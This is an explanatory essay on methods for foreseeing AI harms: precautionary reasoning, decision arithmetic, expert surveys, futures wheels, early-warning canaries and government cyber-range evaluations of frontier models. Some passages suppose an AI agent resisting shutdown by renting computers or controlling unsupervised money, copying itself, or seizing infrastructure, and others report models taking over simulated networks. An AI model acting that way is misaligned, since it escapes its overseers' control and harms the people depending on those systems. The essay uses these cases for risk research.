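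Druzin and colleagues also want developers to carry the burden of proof. They argue that nobody should put an AI product on the market until its potential harms, including any existential threat, are fully understood. Their best reason is that the developer holds most of the information. But they concede that shifting the burden does not yet have enough international support, and in 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach does not by itself shift it. The harms of present AI models also cannot be fully understood, so the rule would amount to a ban, and Sunstein's objection would apply again. Because the rule covers only market releases, it would also miss a dangerous system that a company used only internally.

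A more modest duty would be easier to defend. Under the 2011 opinion, a government that ignores plausible signs of danger breaches its duty of care. It could meet that duty without a ban, by investigating the danger and taking affordable steps against it.

Even then, governments would have to decide how much safety to aim for. The Rio version calls for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, whereas a cost-benefit analysis tests whether the goal is worth reaching. Druzin and colleagues emphasise this difference, and note that Sunstein later proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. For these, he accepts a large margin of safety and recommends the least costly way to achieve it. The two sides are therefore closer than Sunstein's criticism of the strong version suggests, although they could still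 disagree about whether AI poses such a risk.

### When every single step looks safe

People also have to decide what to apply the principle to. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* (2025), a reply to Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh points out that a long series of AI releases could be dangerous even if no single release carries much risk.

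Suppose a regulator intervenes only when the chance of catastrophe reaches 5%, and each new model adds an independent 0.5% chance (both figures are invented). Every model passes if the regulator judges them one at a time. But the chance that at least one of *n* models causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.995ⁿ, which is 4.9% for ten models and 5.4% for eleven, so a regulator who considered them together would stop the eleventh. Vredenburgh adds that a real threshold is likely to be vague, so even a regulator who knows the threshold is close may feel that one more release makes no difference.

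The precautionary principle does not specify whether the regulator should judge one model or all of them. Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose the wider view for AI, because they have often taken a short-term view of climate change.

Part of the problem comes from using a threshold at all. If the regulator multiplied each 0.5% chance by the expected damage and charged the developer that amount, the risk from every release would count, including the first. This would work less well for Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks, where the damage one system does depends on how many others are in use, so someone has to assess all the systems together.

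Vredenburgh's example is banking before the 2008 financial crisis. Over decades, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed robust until it was close to collapse. Waiting for an accident before acting would have worked badly in this case. Central banks now run stress tests to calculate whether a bank could survive a sudden shock. Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests for how vulnerable society is to AI. For example, a city could test whether its hospitals would keep working if an AI system that schedules staff and supplies failed for a week.

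### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that society should focus mainly on resilience, which means becoming better at withstanding and recovering from harm, instead of trying to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which criminals send e-mails that trick people into giving away passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail usually can't distinguish a criminal from a salesperson. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most of the defences outside the model, such as in e-mail filters and web browsers. These also protect people from phishing e-mails written by humans, so they are worth paying for even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

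They also think restricting who may build advanced AI could make society more fragile. The restrictions would be hard to enforce as computing became cheaper, and everyone would come to depend on the few companies that still had permission. A flaw in one company's model could then affect a large part of the economy at once.

Resilience is a form of precaution, because people have to make most of the preparations before the harm occurs. It suits harms that people can recover from, including many of the smaller shocks in Kasirzadeh's account. But it can't help after extinction, and much of the preparation would also fail if an AI system had taken control of the communications and power that a recovery depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor are less troubled by this because they think people will keep control of advanced AI and will have time to adapt. Someone who doubts either claim needs restrictions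 for the harms that nobody could recover from, but can still support resilience measures such as better e-mail filters.

### How many alarms turn out to be false?

If most past precautions had been needless, that would be a reason to expect precautions against AI to be needless too. In 2001, the European Environment Agency (EEA) published a report about hazards that governments had recognised too late. The EEA later acknowledged that the report had left out the opposite mistake, taking precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Hansen and Tickner set out to address this omission in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), which appeared in a second report.

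PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, reported that an analysis of 88 supposed false alarms found only four clear ones. One of the four concerned southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. According to PreventionWeb's announcement, a precautionary approach is nearly always beneficial.

That conclusion does not follow. A critic writing for Cambridge Network objected to Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm, which required that governments had taken preventive action and that there was high confidence that the risk was low. The critic notes that "high confidence" was the reviewers' own judgement. The critic also accuses the EEA of having an environmentalist mission, but that has no bearing on whether the count is right.

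The criticism of the definition is sound. If a government bans a chemical and scientists still can't say 20 years later whether it was dangerous, the ban does not count as a false alarm, even though nobody has shown it was needed. A ban can also prevent people from finding out, because they stop using the chemical. The four clear cases are therefore a minimum for the number of false alarms.

The review shows that critics of precaution had often called something a false alarm without good evidence. It can't show how often precautions are needless, because its 88 cases were ones that people had already complained about. Measuring that would require taking a fair sample of all precautions and finding out what would have happened without them. Even a reliable rate would not settle whether precaution is justified, because a precaution can be worthwhile when most alarms are false, just as a smoke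 alarm that goes off 20 times for burnt toast and once for a fire may still save a family.

### What is it worth to wait and find out?

Besides acting or not acting on the evidence they already have, people can use foresight to learn more before making an irreversible decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that people who expect to learn more should count the loss of later choices against an irreversible step, even if they don't mind taking risks. For example, a preserved wilderness can still be developed next year, but once a developer has destroyed it, nobody can decide to preserve it. The benefit of keeping a choice open is called option value.

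An invented example shows how this could work for an AI system. There is a 5% chance that the system is harmful. If a company releases it now, society gains 10 if the system is safe and loses 100 if it is harmful. On average, releasing now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 9.5 − 5 = 4.5.

That is better than never releasing the system, which is worth 0. But suppose a study could establish for certain whether the system is harmful, and the delay would cut the gain from a safe system to 8. The company would then release the system only if it was safe, so waiting is worth

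0.95 × 8 = 7.6.

Waiting for the study yields 3.1 more than releasing now, even though releasing now is better than nothing. If the study took no time, knowing the answer would raise the result from 4.5 to 9.5, so the value of the information is 5. The delay reduces that value by 1.9.

Now suppose people could stop the harm soon after release, reducing the loss from 100 to 10. Releasing now is then worth 9.5 − 0.5 = 9.0, which is more than waiting is worth, and the same holds for any loss below 38. This illustrates the case for resilience, because better defences reduce the loss and therefore the need to delay.

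Real studies make mistakes. Suppose the study detects only 60% of harmful systems and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones, and the company releases whatever the study clears. Waiting then gives

0.95 × 0.8 × 8 − 0.05 × 0.4 × 100 = 6.08 − 2.00 = 4.08,

which is slightly worse than releasing now. If the wrong flags stay at 20%, the study has to detect about 68% of harmful systems before waiting breaks even.

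| Situation | Release now | Wait for the study | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect study, harm cannot be stopped | 4.5 | 7.6 | Wait |
| Perfect study, harm can be stopped at a loss of 10 | 9.0 | 7.6 | Release |
| Study detects 60% and wrongly flags 20%, harm cannot be stopped | 4.5 | 4.08 | Release |

The example also shows why a count of false alarms can be misleading. Suppose the study detected 70% of harmful systems and still wrongly flagged 20% of safe ones. Of every 1,000 systems, it would correctly flag 35 and wrongly flag 190, so 84% of its alarms would be false. Yet waiting for the study would be worth 4.58, slightly more than releasing now.

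Research helps the company decide whether to wait only if it narrows down the probability of harm, shows whether people could stop the harm once it began, or makes the tests more accurate. Narrowing down the probability matters a great deal here, because waiting for a perfect study is the better choice only if the probability of harm is above about 2%.

The best choice changes again if the possible loss is 10,000 instead of 100. Releasing the system now would be worth about −490, and waiting for the study that detects 60% of harmful systems would be worth about −194, so never releasing it would be best. The study would have to detect nearly 99% of harmful systems before it was worth releasing the ones it cleared.

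### How much weight should a bad outcome get?

These averages treat a loss of 100 as ten times as important as a gain of 10. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that reasonable people can give bad outcomes more weight than that. Her rule starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. An ordinary average uses the probability itself as the weight. A cautious person uses a smaller weight, such as the probability squared in Buchak's illustrations.

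In the example, the worst result of releasing the system now is −100, and there is a 95% chance of a result 110 higher. The ordinary calculation gives −100 + 0.95 × 110 = 4.5, as before. The cautious calculation gives −100 + 0.95² × 110, or about −0.7, which makes releasing now worse than never releasing. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for waiting for the imperfect study, so waiting becomes the cautious person's best choice, although the facts are the same.

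Buchak offers this as an alternative to the strong precautionary principle. It gives weight to both disasters and the downsides of precautions, so a large enough benefit can still justify a risk. Her rule also covers decisions made on behalf of other people. She thinks a decision-maker who does not know how those people feel about risk should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She applies this to future generations and the climate, but it also fits AI well, because most of the people who would suffer from a loss of control have no say in whether a company releases a model.

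A defender of faster progress could answer that future people also have no say in whether they lose a cure. Buchak's rule counts that loss, but gives the loss less weight if those people would still have a tolerable life without the cure. This reduction doesn't apply if going without the cure is among the worst outcomes.

### Can people learn about a harm without using the technology?

The worked example assumes that a study can find the harm while the system is off the market. Economists disagree about whether that is possible, which is partly why they have reached opposite conclusions about how fast society should adopt AI.

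In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity but might allow disastrous misuse. The longer no disaster occurs, the more confident people become that the technology is safe. If one does occur, some industries may be unable to go back to the old technology. The best policy in the model is to adopt the technology slowly at first and then speed up. Unregulated firms adopt it too quickly because they don't bear all the damage.

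If the possible damage from a technology is large and grows with its productivity, faster improvement can justify slower adoption. A more productive technology would also do more damage if things went wrong, so there is more to gain from learning about the risks before adopting it widely.

Joshua Gans found in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they discover harms only when people use AI in the real world, slower adoption also slows learning. It can then be better to adopt AI sooner, so that people can find problems and respond to them. The argument is stronger if people can stop using the technology when they find a problem.

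In the worked example, if nobody learns anything during a two-year delay, the company releases the same system later for a smaller gain. Releasing it then is worth 7.6 − 5 = 2.6, compared with 4.5 for releasing it now. The case for waiting therefore depends on someone using the time to learn.

Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Physicists could use an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, without exploding a bomb. Developers can similarly test whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen before they release it. But standard tests largely missed the extra errors in the models trained to sound warmer. Effects on wages, or on how much people trust what they read, are even harder to reproduce in a laboratory.

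A limited release can sometimes show whether a system is harmful while avoiding most of the danger. Suppose the company gives the system to a tenth of its users, and any harm is certain to show up among them. If the system is harmful, the loss is 10 instead of 100. If it proves safe, everyone gets it later, for the reduced gain of 8. The limited release is then worth 7.6 − 0.5 = 7.1, nearly as much as the perfect study and much more than releasing the system to everyone at once.

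A small trial works only if the harm stays in proportion to the number of users and appears before the wider release. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice meets both conditions reasonably well. An agent that can copy itself to other computers does not, because a single user could be enough to start the harm. Gradual disempowerment would probably not show up in a small trial, since firms that had handed decisions to AI could still hire people from the many firms that hadn't.

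## How do researchers use human judgement to foresee harms?

When a harm would not show up in a small trial, people have to rely on judgement about whether and how it could happen. Researchers can survey many experts for probabilities, or hold a workshop where a few people work out what might follow from a new product. A survey shows how worried people are about harms already identified, while a workshop can uncover new ones but provides little evidence of how likely they are.

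### Asking the same experts three times

In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several anonymous rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Because nobody knows who wrote what, people are less likely to defer to the most famous person in the group. Reading the reasons also helps experts notice when they disagree only because they understood a question differently.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts estimated the severity only of those they knew about. It had three rounds:

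1. In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show what they expected over the next five years.
2. In October, they saw how the whole group had answered and read the reasons, without names. They could then change their ratings.
3. In November, they did the same with the results of the second round. In all, 214 experts completed all three rounds.

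Experts give more information when they divide points among possible outcomes than when they give a single best guess. Two experts might both think substantial harm is the most likely result, but one might put 1 point on catastrophe and the other 20.

A catastrophe here meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. This is much milder than an existential catastrophe, which humanity would never recover from.

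The experts estimated each risk under two sets of assumptions. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe for the five risks that the experts rated most severe overall:

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
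|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% | 5% to 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are an AI system's abilities to do things such as deceive people, design weapons and spread to other computers. The term covers harm caused by people misusing these abilities and harm the system causes unprompted. "Competitive dynamics" means companies or countries racing one another and releasing unsafe systems as a result.

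Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. With mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

### What do these percentages mean?

Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. Nobody knows whether these experts are well calibrated.

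The 95% interval shows roughly how much the average might have changed if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar experts, so it does not solve this problem. If experts of this kind all worry too much, the interval could be narrow and still exclude the correct value.

The experts surveyed may have overestimated the risks. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and these experts rated the dangers they had chosen to specialise in. In earlier forecasting tournaments, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than generalists with good forecasting records did. Saeri and colleagues say their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude, but this is a loose standard under which estimates of 2% and 20% would also agree.

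The numbers are also hard to interpret because the definition of catastrophe equates a million deaths with a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. One expert may have been thinking of an epidemic and another of a very expensive cyberattack, so 21.5% is not the chance that AI will kill a million people. In a pilot test, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

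Saeri and colleagues caution against combining their results as if the risks were independent, because the catastrophes are probably correlated. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Some of the categories also overlap. For example, an epidemic that somebody started with help from AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be only 21.5%, the same as for the most likely risk.

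The figures for mitigations have a different weakness. The researchers described the mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a hotline for reporting incidents and another a strict licensing system. The fall from 21.5% to 12% therefore does not measure the effect of any particular precaution.

The ranking is probably more useful than the percentages, since it would stay the same if every expert exaggerated equally. But only some of the experts, between 34 and 163, rated each risk, and some specialists may be gloomier than others. Saeri and colleagues also asked all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, and power centralisation came second. Relying too much on AI came eighth, although it ranked only 20th by severity. We can be fairly confident that these experts see weapons, cyberattacks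 and concentrated power as major dangers. The exact order is much less reliable, especially as the intervals for the top four risks overlap.

The experts also rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to these risks, and the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators, as the most responsible for dealing with them. More data could settle some disagreements about who is vulnerable, but disagreements about responsibility are harder to settle because they depend on how much blame people think a company deserves for what others do with its product.

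### Asking many researchers once

A single-round survey takes less of people's time, so it can reach many more of them, but they don't see one another's reasons. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of the latest survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published in six leading conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

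In one question, AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, but some very high answers raised the mean to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

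*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer to this question in the previous survey was 5%. The median rose to 10% in one year, but people like to answer in round numbers, so it can jump that far without most people having changed their minds by much.

The low response rate means the results could be far off. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely to reply as everyone else. Then the 51% among those who answered would correspond to only about 34% of those invited. If the less worried researchers were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be about 68%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underestimate how robust the survey is because of misunderstandings. But even a well-designed survey can't show how the people who didn't reply would have answered. The survey also probably includes too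 few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the places where AI Impacts looked for names.

### How much does the wording matter?

AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2042. The equivalent date for when every occupation could be automated was 2098. Jobs consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts is not sure what caused it. Quoting only one of the dates gives a misleading picture of what researchers expect.

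The extinction question has a related problem, because it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power. A researcher who answers 10% might put nearly all of that probability on people surviving but losing control over their future.

Naming a harm also changes how many people express concern about it. In the AI Impacts survey, 46% of researchers expressed substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals. Portfolio compares this with another survey, in which more than 4,000 AI researchers had to name their main concern themselves and only 3% named existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can find a danger serious when someone mentions it and still worry more about something else. In the AI Impacts survey too, more researchers worried about false information (83%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%) than about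 AI with badly chosen goals.

Most respondents (72%) wanted more or much more research on AI safety, but they were divided about the pace of AI development. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Many researchers evidently want more safety research without wanting AI development to slow down.

Opinion may have changed since researchers answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But the difference in wording could explain part of the gap, because respondents to the newer survey were asked whether to slow or stop frontier AI, while respondents to the AI Impacts survey were asked which pace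 would make them most optimistic.

### Working outwards from one change

Before researchers can survey people about how likely a harm is, somebody has to think of it. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes one way to do this, called a futures wheel. A group writes a new development in the middle of a large sheet of paper and asks what would happen if it occurred. They write the answers in a ring around it, keeping those that everyone finds plausible. They then ask the same question about each answer to make a second ring, and again for a third.

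Suppose the development in the middle is that most households let an AI agent handle their payments. Here are two of the many chains that a group might draw:

| Order | What might happen | Precaution it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| First | People stop checking individual payments | The agent asks before it pays anyone new |
| Second | Criminals write fake invoices designed to fool agents | Banks hold the first payment to a new account for a day |
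| Third | Banks and AI companies argue over who must refund the victims, who meanwhile cannot pay their rent | Lawmakers decide in advance who pays, with a deadline for refunds |
| First | Agents move savings to whichever bank pays the most interest | Customers set a limit on how much an agent can move in a day |
| Second | Thousands of agents react to the same rumour and withdraw money from one bank on the same afternoon | Regulators use simulated agents to test how banks would cope |
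| Third | The bank fails, and agents start to withdraw money from similar banks | Regulators prepare a way to pause automated withdrawals, while people can still withdraw money themselves |

The wheel helps people think beyond the most obvious harm. A developer who thought only about fraud might never realise that agents could cause a bank run while doing exactly what each customer wanted. The wheel also shows where a simple precaution could prevent several later effects. If agents asked before paying a new recipient, many of the fake invoices would go unpaid, and there would be fewer disputes over refunds.

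But the wheel does not show how likely any of this is. If each step had a 50% chance of following from the one before, a third-order effect would have only a 12.5% chance. People can easily forget this after an hour discussing the collapse of a bank. The wheel also leads only outwards, so it tends to leave out reactions that would interrupt a chain. For instance, customers might start checking their payments again after the first few fake invoices.

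### Acting out a race

Researchers use role-play games to explore how people behave when a rival is about to beat them, which a futures wheel leaves out. In Intelligence Rising, a game about the development of very powerful AI, teams of players represent governments and AI companies. In each turn, the teams choose what to research, negotiate with one another and decide what to keep secret. Facilitators work out the consequences, and the next turn starts from there.

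A player in charge of an AI company might plan to spend two turns on safety, then abandon the plan on hearing that a rival is close to a breakthrough. Someone who fills in a survey doesn't feel that pressure and may honestly answer that companies should test their systems for longer. After 43 games, the facilitators reported that races between teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was very important for avoiding catastrophe.

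This kind of game is useful for finding weak points in a plan, but it is poor evidence of what real leaders would do, because the players don't have to live with the consequences of their decisions. The designers also write the rules, and if the rules give a large advantage to whoever builds powerful AI first, players will race to build it. Frequent races in the game show that those rules encourage racing, but researchers would need other evidence to show that the real world works the same way.

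### Looking for early warning signs

People can also use their ideas about how a harm might happen to decide which warning signs to watch for. Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a method for this in 2021. They called the warning signs "artificial canaries", after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of poisonous gas.

A group first chooses an event it wants to be warned about. Experts then list the developments that could lead to it and draw arrows from each cause to its effects. A good canary, or warning sign, is an early development with many arrows leading out of it, because it makes several later steps possible. Finally, the group decides who will watch for the canary and what they will do when it appears.

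Suppose experts are mapping what could lead to an AI agent keeping itself running after its developer tries to shut it down. They might draw arrows to this event from renting computers and from paying people to help. They might then notice that the agent could do either once it controlled money without supervision. The canary would be the first confirmed case of an agent using a bank account that no person was checking. Payment companies could agree beforehand that if this happened, they would require a named person to approve each agent's spending.

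The map gives researchers a reason to watch one of these developments first, which an ordinary list of worrying abilities would not do. They can also use the map to decide which abilities to test for in new models.

However, the canary helps only if the map is right. An agent that found a password to some rented machines, as in the earlier scenario, would not need a bank account, so the canary would give no warning. Experts could also be wrong about the arrows. Chess programs beat the world champion without the broad intelligence that many people once thought a computer would need to play chess well. And a warning may come too late if the remaining steps take a few days and the response takes a year.

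### Assessing the harms of a particular product

Companies and public bodies often need to know about the harms of one product rather than of AI in general. In an impact assessment, they look for the product's possible benefits and harms, and for ways to reduce the harms. The European Union's AI Act requires risk assessments for some AI systems.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, in *ECHO*, start from biases that can enter a system while people build or use it. For example, training data may leave out part of the population, or a hospital may use a program to make decisions when its designers meant it only to advise doctors. The method has four steps:

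1. The researchers list the people who affect the system or are affected by it. They include people who have no part in building or running it, such as patients and job applicants.
2. They turn each bias into a vignette, a short made-up story about the system going wrong.
3. Participants and a language model read the vignettes and choose the harms that might follow, such as losing an opportunity or losing privacy.
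4. The researchers put the answers in a table called an ethical matrix, with people in the rows, biases in the columns and harms in the cells.

A vignette might describe a system for diagnosing skin disease that was trained mostly on pictures of light skin. A patient with dark skin might think of a missed diagnosis, and a doctor might think of having to repeat the system's work. The matrix records both answers and the design decision they came from, so a developer knows what to fix.

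Tantalaki and colleagues tried ECHO on disease diagnosis and hiring, and found that the harms people connected with a bias depended on the setting. This suggests that a developer can't simply copy a list of harms from one industry to another. But the matrix records what people think a bias could do, and nobody has checked whether those harms follow in practice. ECHO will also miss harms that don't begin with a bias, such as a bank run that unbiased agents could take part in.

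Developers can also look at what has gone wrong with other AI systems. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents. The tool looks for shared features, such as the same kind of technology or user, and ranks the incidents that seem most relevant. A language model then suggests how something similar might happen with the new product.

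In Tang and colleagues' evaluation, a language model preferred the tool's recommendations to those of a simpler system in 86.2% of comparisons. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the tool learned from relevance scores that also came from a language model. A recommendation can look relevant even if the product never causes that harm. A method that starts from past incidents is least useful for a harm with no precedent, although it could still help with the early steps. For example, a record of someone tricking a chatbot into giving a refund would be a good reason to worry about fake invoices.

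### Can language models help people brainstorm?

Language models can produce ideas quickly, so researchers have tested whether they can help to foresee harms. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate groups of participants completing futures wheels for four products. These were a chatbot companion (which many people already use), an AI toy, a chatbot for grieving people, and a "Death App" for the end of life (which exists only as an idea).

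The models produced between 86 and 110 consequences across 30 runs for each product. Fröhling and colleagues removed duplicates and kept 103 systemic risks, meaning effects that could spread widely through society. They also ran futures wheels with 42 experts and 42 laypeople, some of whom could ask an AI system for suggestions. Another 290 experts then rated the risks from the models and the people.

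The models' lists covered more systemic risks, which affect society as a whole. The share of systemic risks in people's lists was as low as 24% for one product. The experts in the futures wheels named fewer risks than the models, but the raters considered them more likely. Laypeople named more emotionally powerful concerns. The comparison may favour the models, because the researchers had already filtered the models' ideas for systemic risks, and people's lists may not have gone through the same filter. The ratings are also harder to compare because different experts rated the two sets of risks.

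The models still missed some risks. Fröhling and colleagues showed seven leading specialists 85 of the risks the models had identified, and the specialists added another 19, nearly a fifth of the combined list.

Govers and colleagues tested AI assistance in teams working face to face. They designed the assistance in five workshops with 28 people and then tried it in ten more workshops with 54. Some teams used a futures wheel, and some started from a blank page. The rest used empathy mapping, in which they imagined what a particular person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels. AI assistance improved the quality of the assessments for a chatbot companion, but made little difference to quality for a system that allocates kidneys to transplant patients.

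This is probably because language models are trained on a great deal of text about chatbots but less about how a transplant unit works. A nurse might point out that patients who live far from the hospital cannot accept a kidney at two in the morning. A system that quickly moves on to the next patient would keep passing over the same people. A language model could in principle produce this idea, but it might also produce dozens of equally plausible ones that do not match what happens on the ward.

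Tantalaki and colleagues combine a model's answers with people's because, they say, models can also easily miss harms that depend on personal experience. In the RiskLens study, 21 people familiar with AI used the tool and pointed out considerations it had left out. In response, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, including which vulnerable groups a product affects, which laws apply and what safeguards already exist. Fröhling and colleagues note that earlier tools built on language models tended to list immediate harms and neglect effects on society. The futures wheel, which involves repeatedly asking what would happen next, may have helped their own models avoid this.

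The timing of the help matters too. Participants in the workshops used AI less while thinking of ideas and more while sorting them and planning what to do. They also preferred to ask for help themselves. Govers and colleagues recommend that in the early stage AI should give hints only when a group is stuck, and otherwise do tedious work such as grouping similar notes. This also keeps the team thinking about the harms, which it may need to recognise later.

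Asking language models for probabilities is less promising. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' extinction question. Their 10% matches the researchers' median in the latest AI Impacts survey. According to the study, however, the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect their training data, which include published surveys of experts. Treating the models as 241 additional experts would therefore mean counting the same surveys repeatedly.

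### Who takes part?

Before and after a public event at Harvard University, organisers asked the audience a version of AI Impacts' extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. People who attend an event about existential risk are likely to be worried about it already, but this explains only part of the difference. The organisers had also changed the wording and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey. It is not known how much of the difference comes from the choice of participants.

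The same problem affects interviews with insiders. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative, with too many from safety teams. The interviewees may know things that outsiders do not, so their reasons are worth hearing, but their answers are not a sound basis for estimating what employees in general believe.

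Choosing a broader group of experts doesn't remove the difficulty. In the Delphi study, 79% of participants came from Europe or North America and 68% were men. Experts can also differ from the public. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts know more about the technology, but their careers depend on it, and they may be less likely to lose their jobs to it.

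When researchers list possible harms, it helps to invite people with very different lives. An engineer thinking about the payment agent may worry about stolen passwords. A woman whose husband controls the household's money may realise that the agent would notify him of every bus ticket she buys. One person is enough to add this harm to the list, even if her situation is unusual.

Her experience is much less helpful for estimating how common the harm would be, because she doesn't know how many other households are like hers. The researchers could find out by surveying households, but they might never have thought to ask the question if they had invited only engineers to the workshop.

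## What can tests of present AI systems show about later harms?

To find out whether an AI agent can break into a company's computers, researchers have to give it a network to attack and see how far it gets, since workshop discussions can only raise the possibility. They also train flaws into models on purpose, run trials that compare people who have a model's help with people who don't, and extend the trend from past models to future ones. All of this evidence comes from systems that already exist, so any conclusion about a harm that hasn't happened needs a further argument.

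### Can the model do it at all?

In a capability evaluation, researchers test a model for a dangerous ability. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) runs such tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates people would need about 20 hours to complete.

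Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first to complete all 32 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting steps makes the range useful as an early warning, because a rising average shows that models are getting closer before any of them succeeds. A record of only passes and failures would have shown only failures until April.

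AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a later round in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and 6 successes with a rate between about 26% and 88%. Judging by this cyber range alone, the newer version might be no better than the old one. But it also completed a second range, which no model had finished before, and this is stronger evidence of improvement.

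A success in a test is more informative than a failure. A single success proves that the model can do the task under those conditions. But a model that fails ten times out of ten could still have a success rate of up to about 26%, so ten failures are weak evidence that it is safe.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6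 Sol failed every time.

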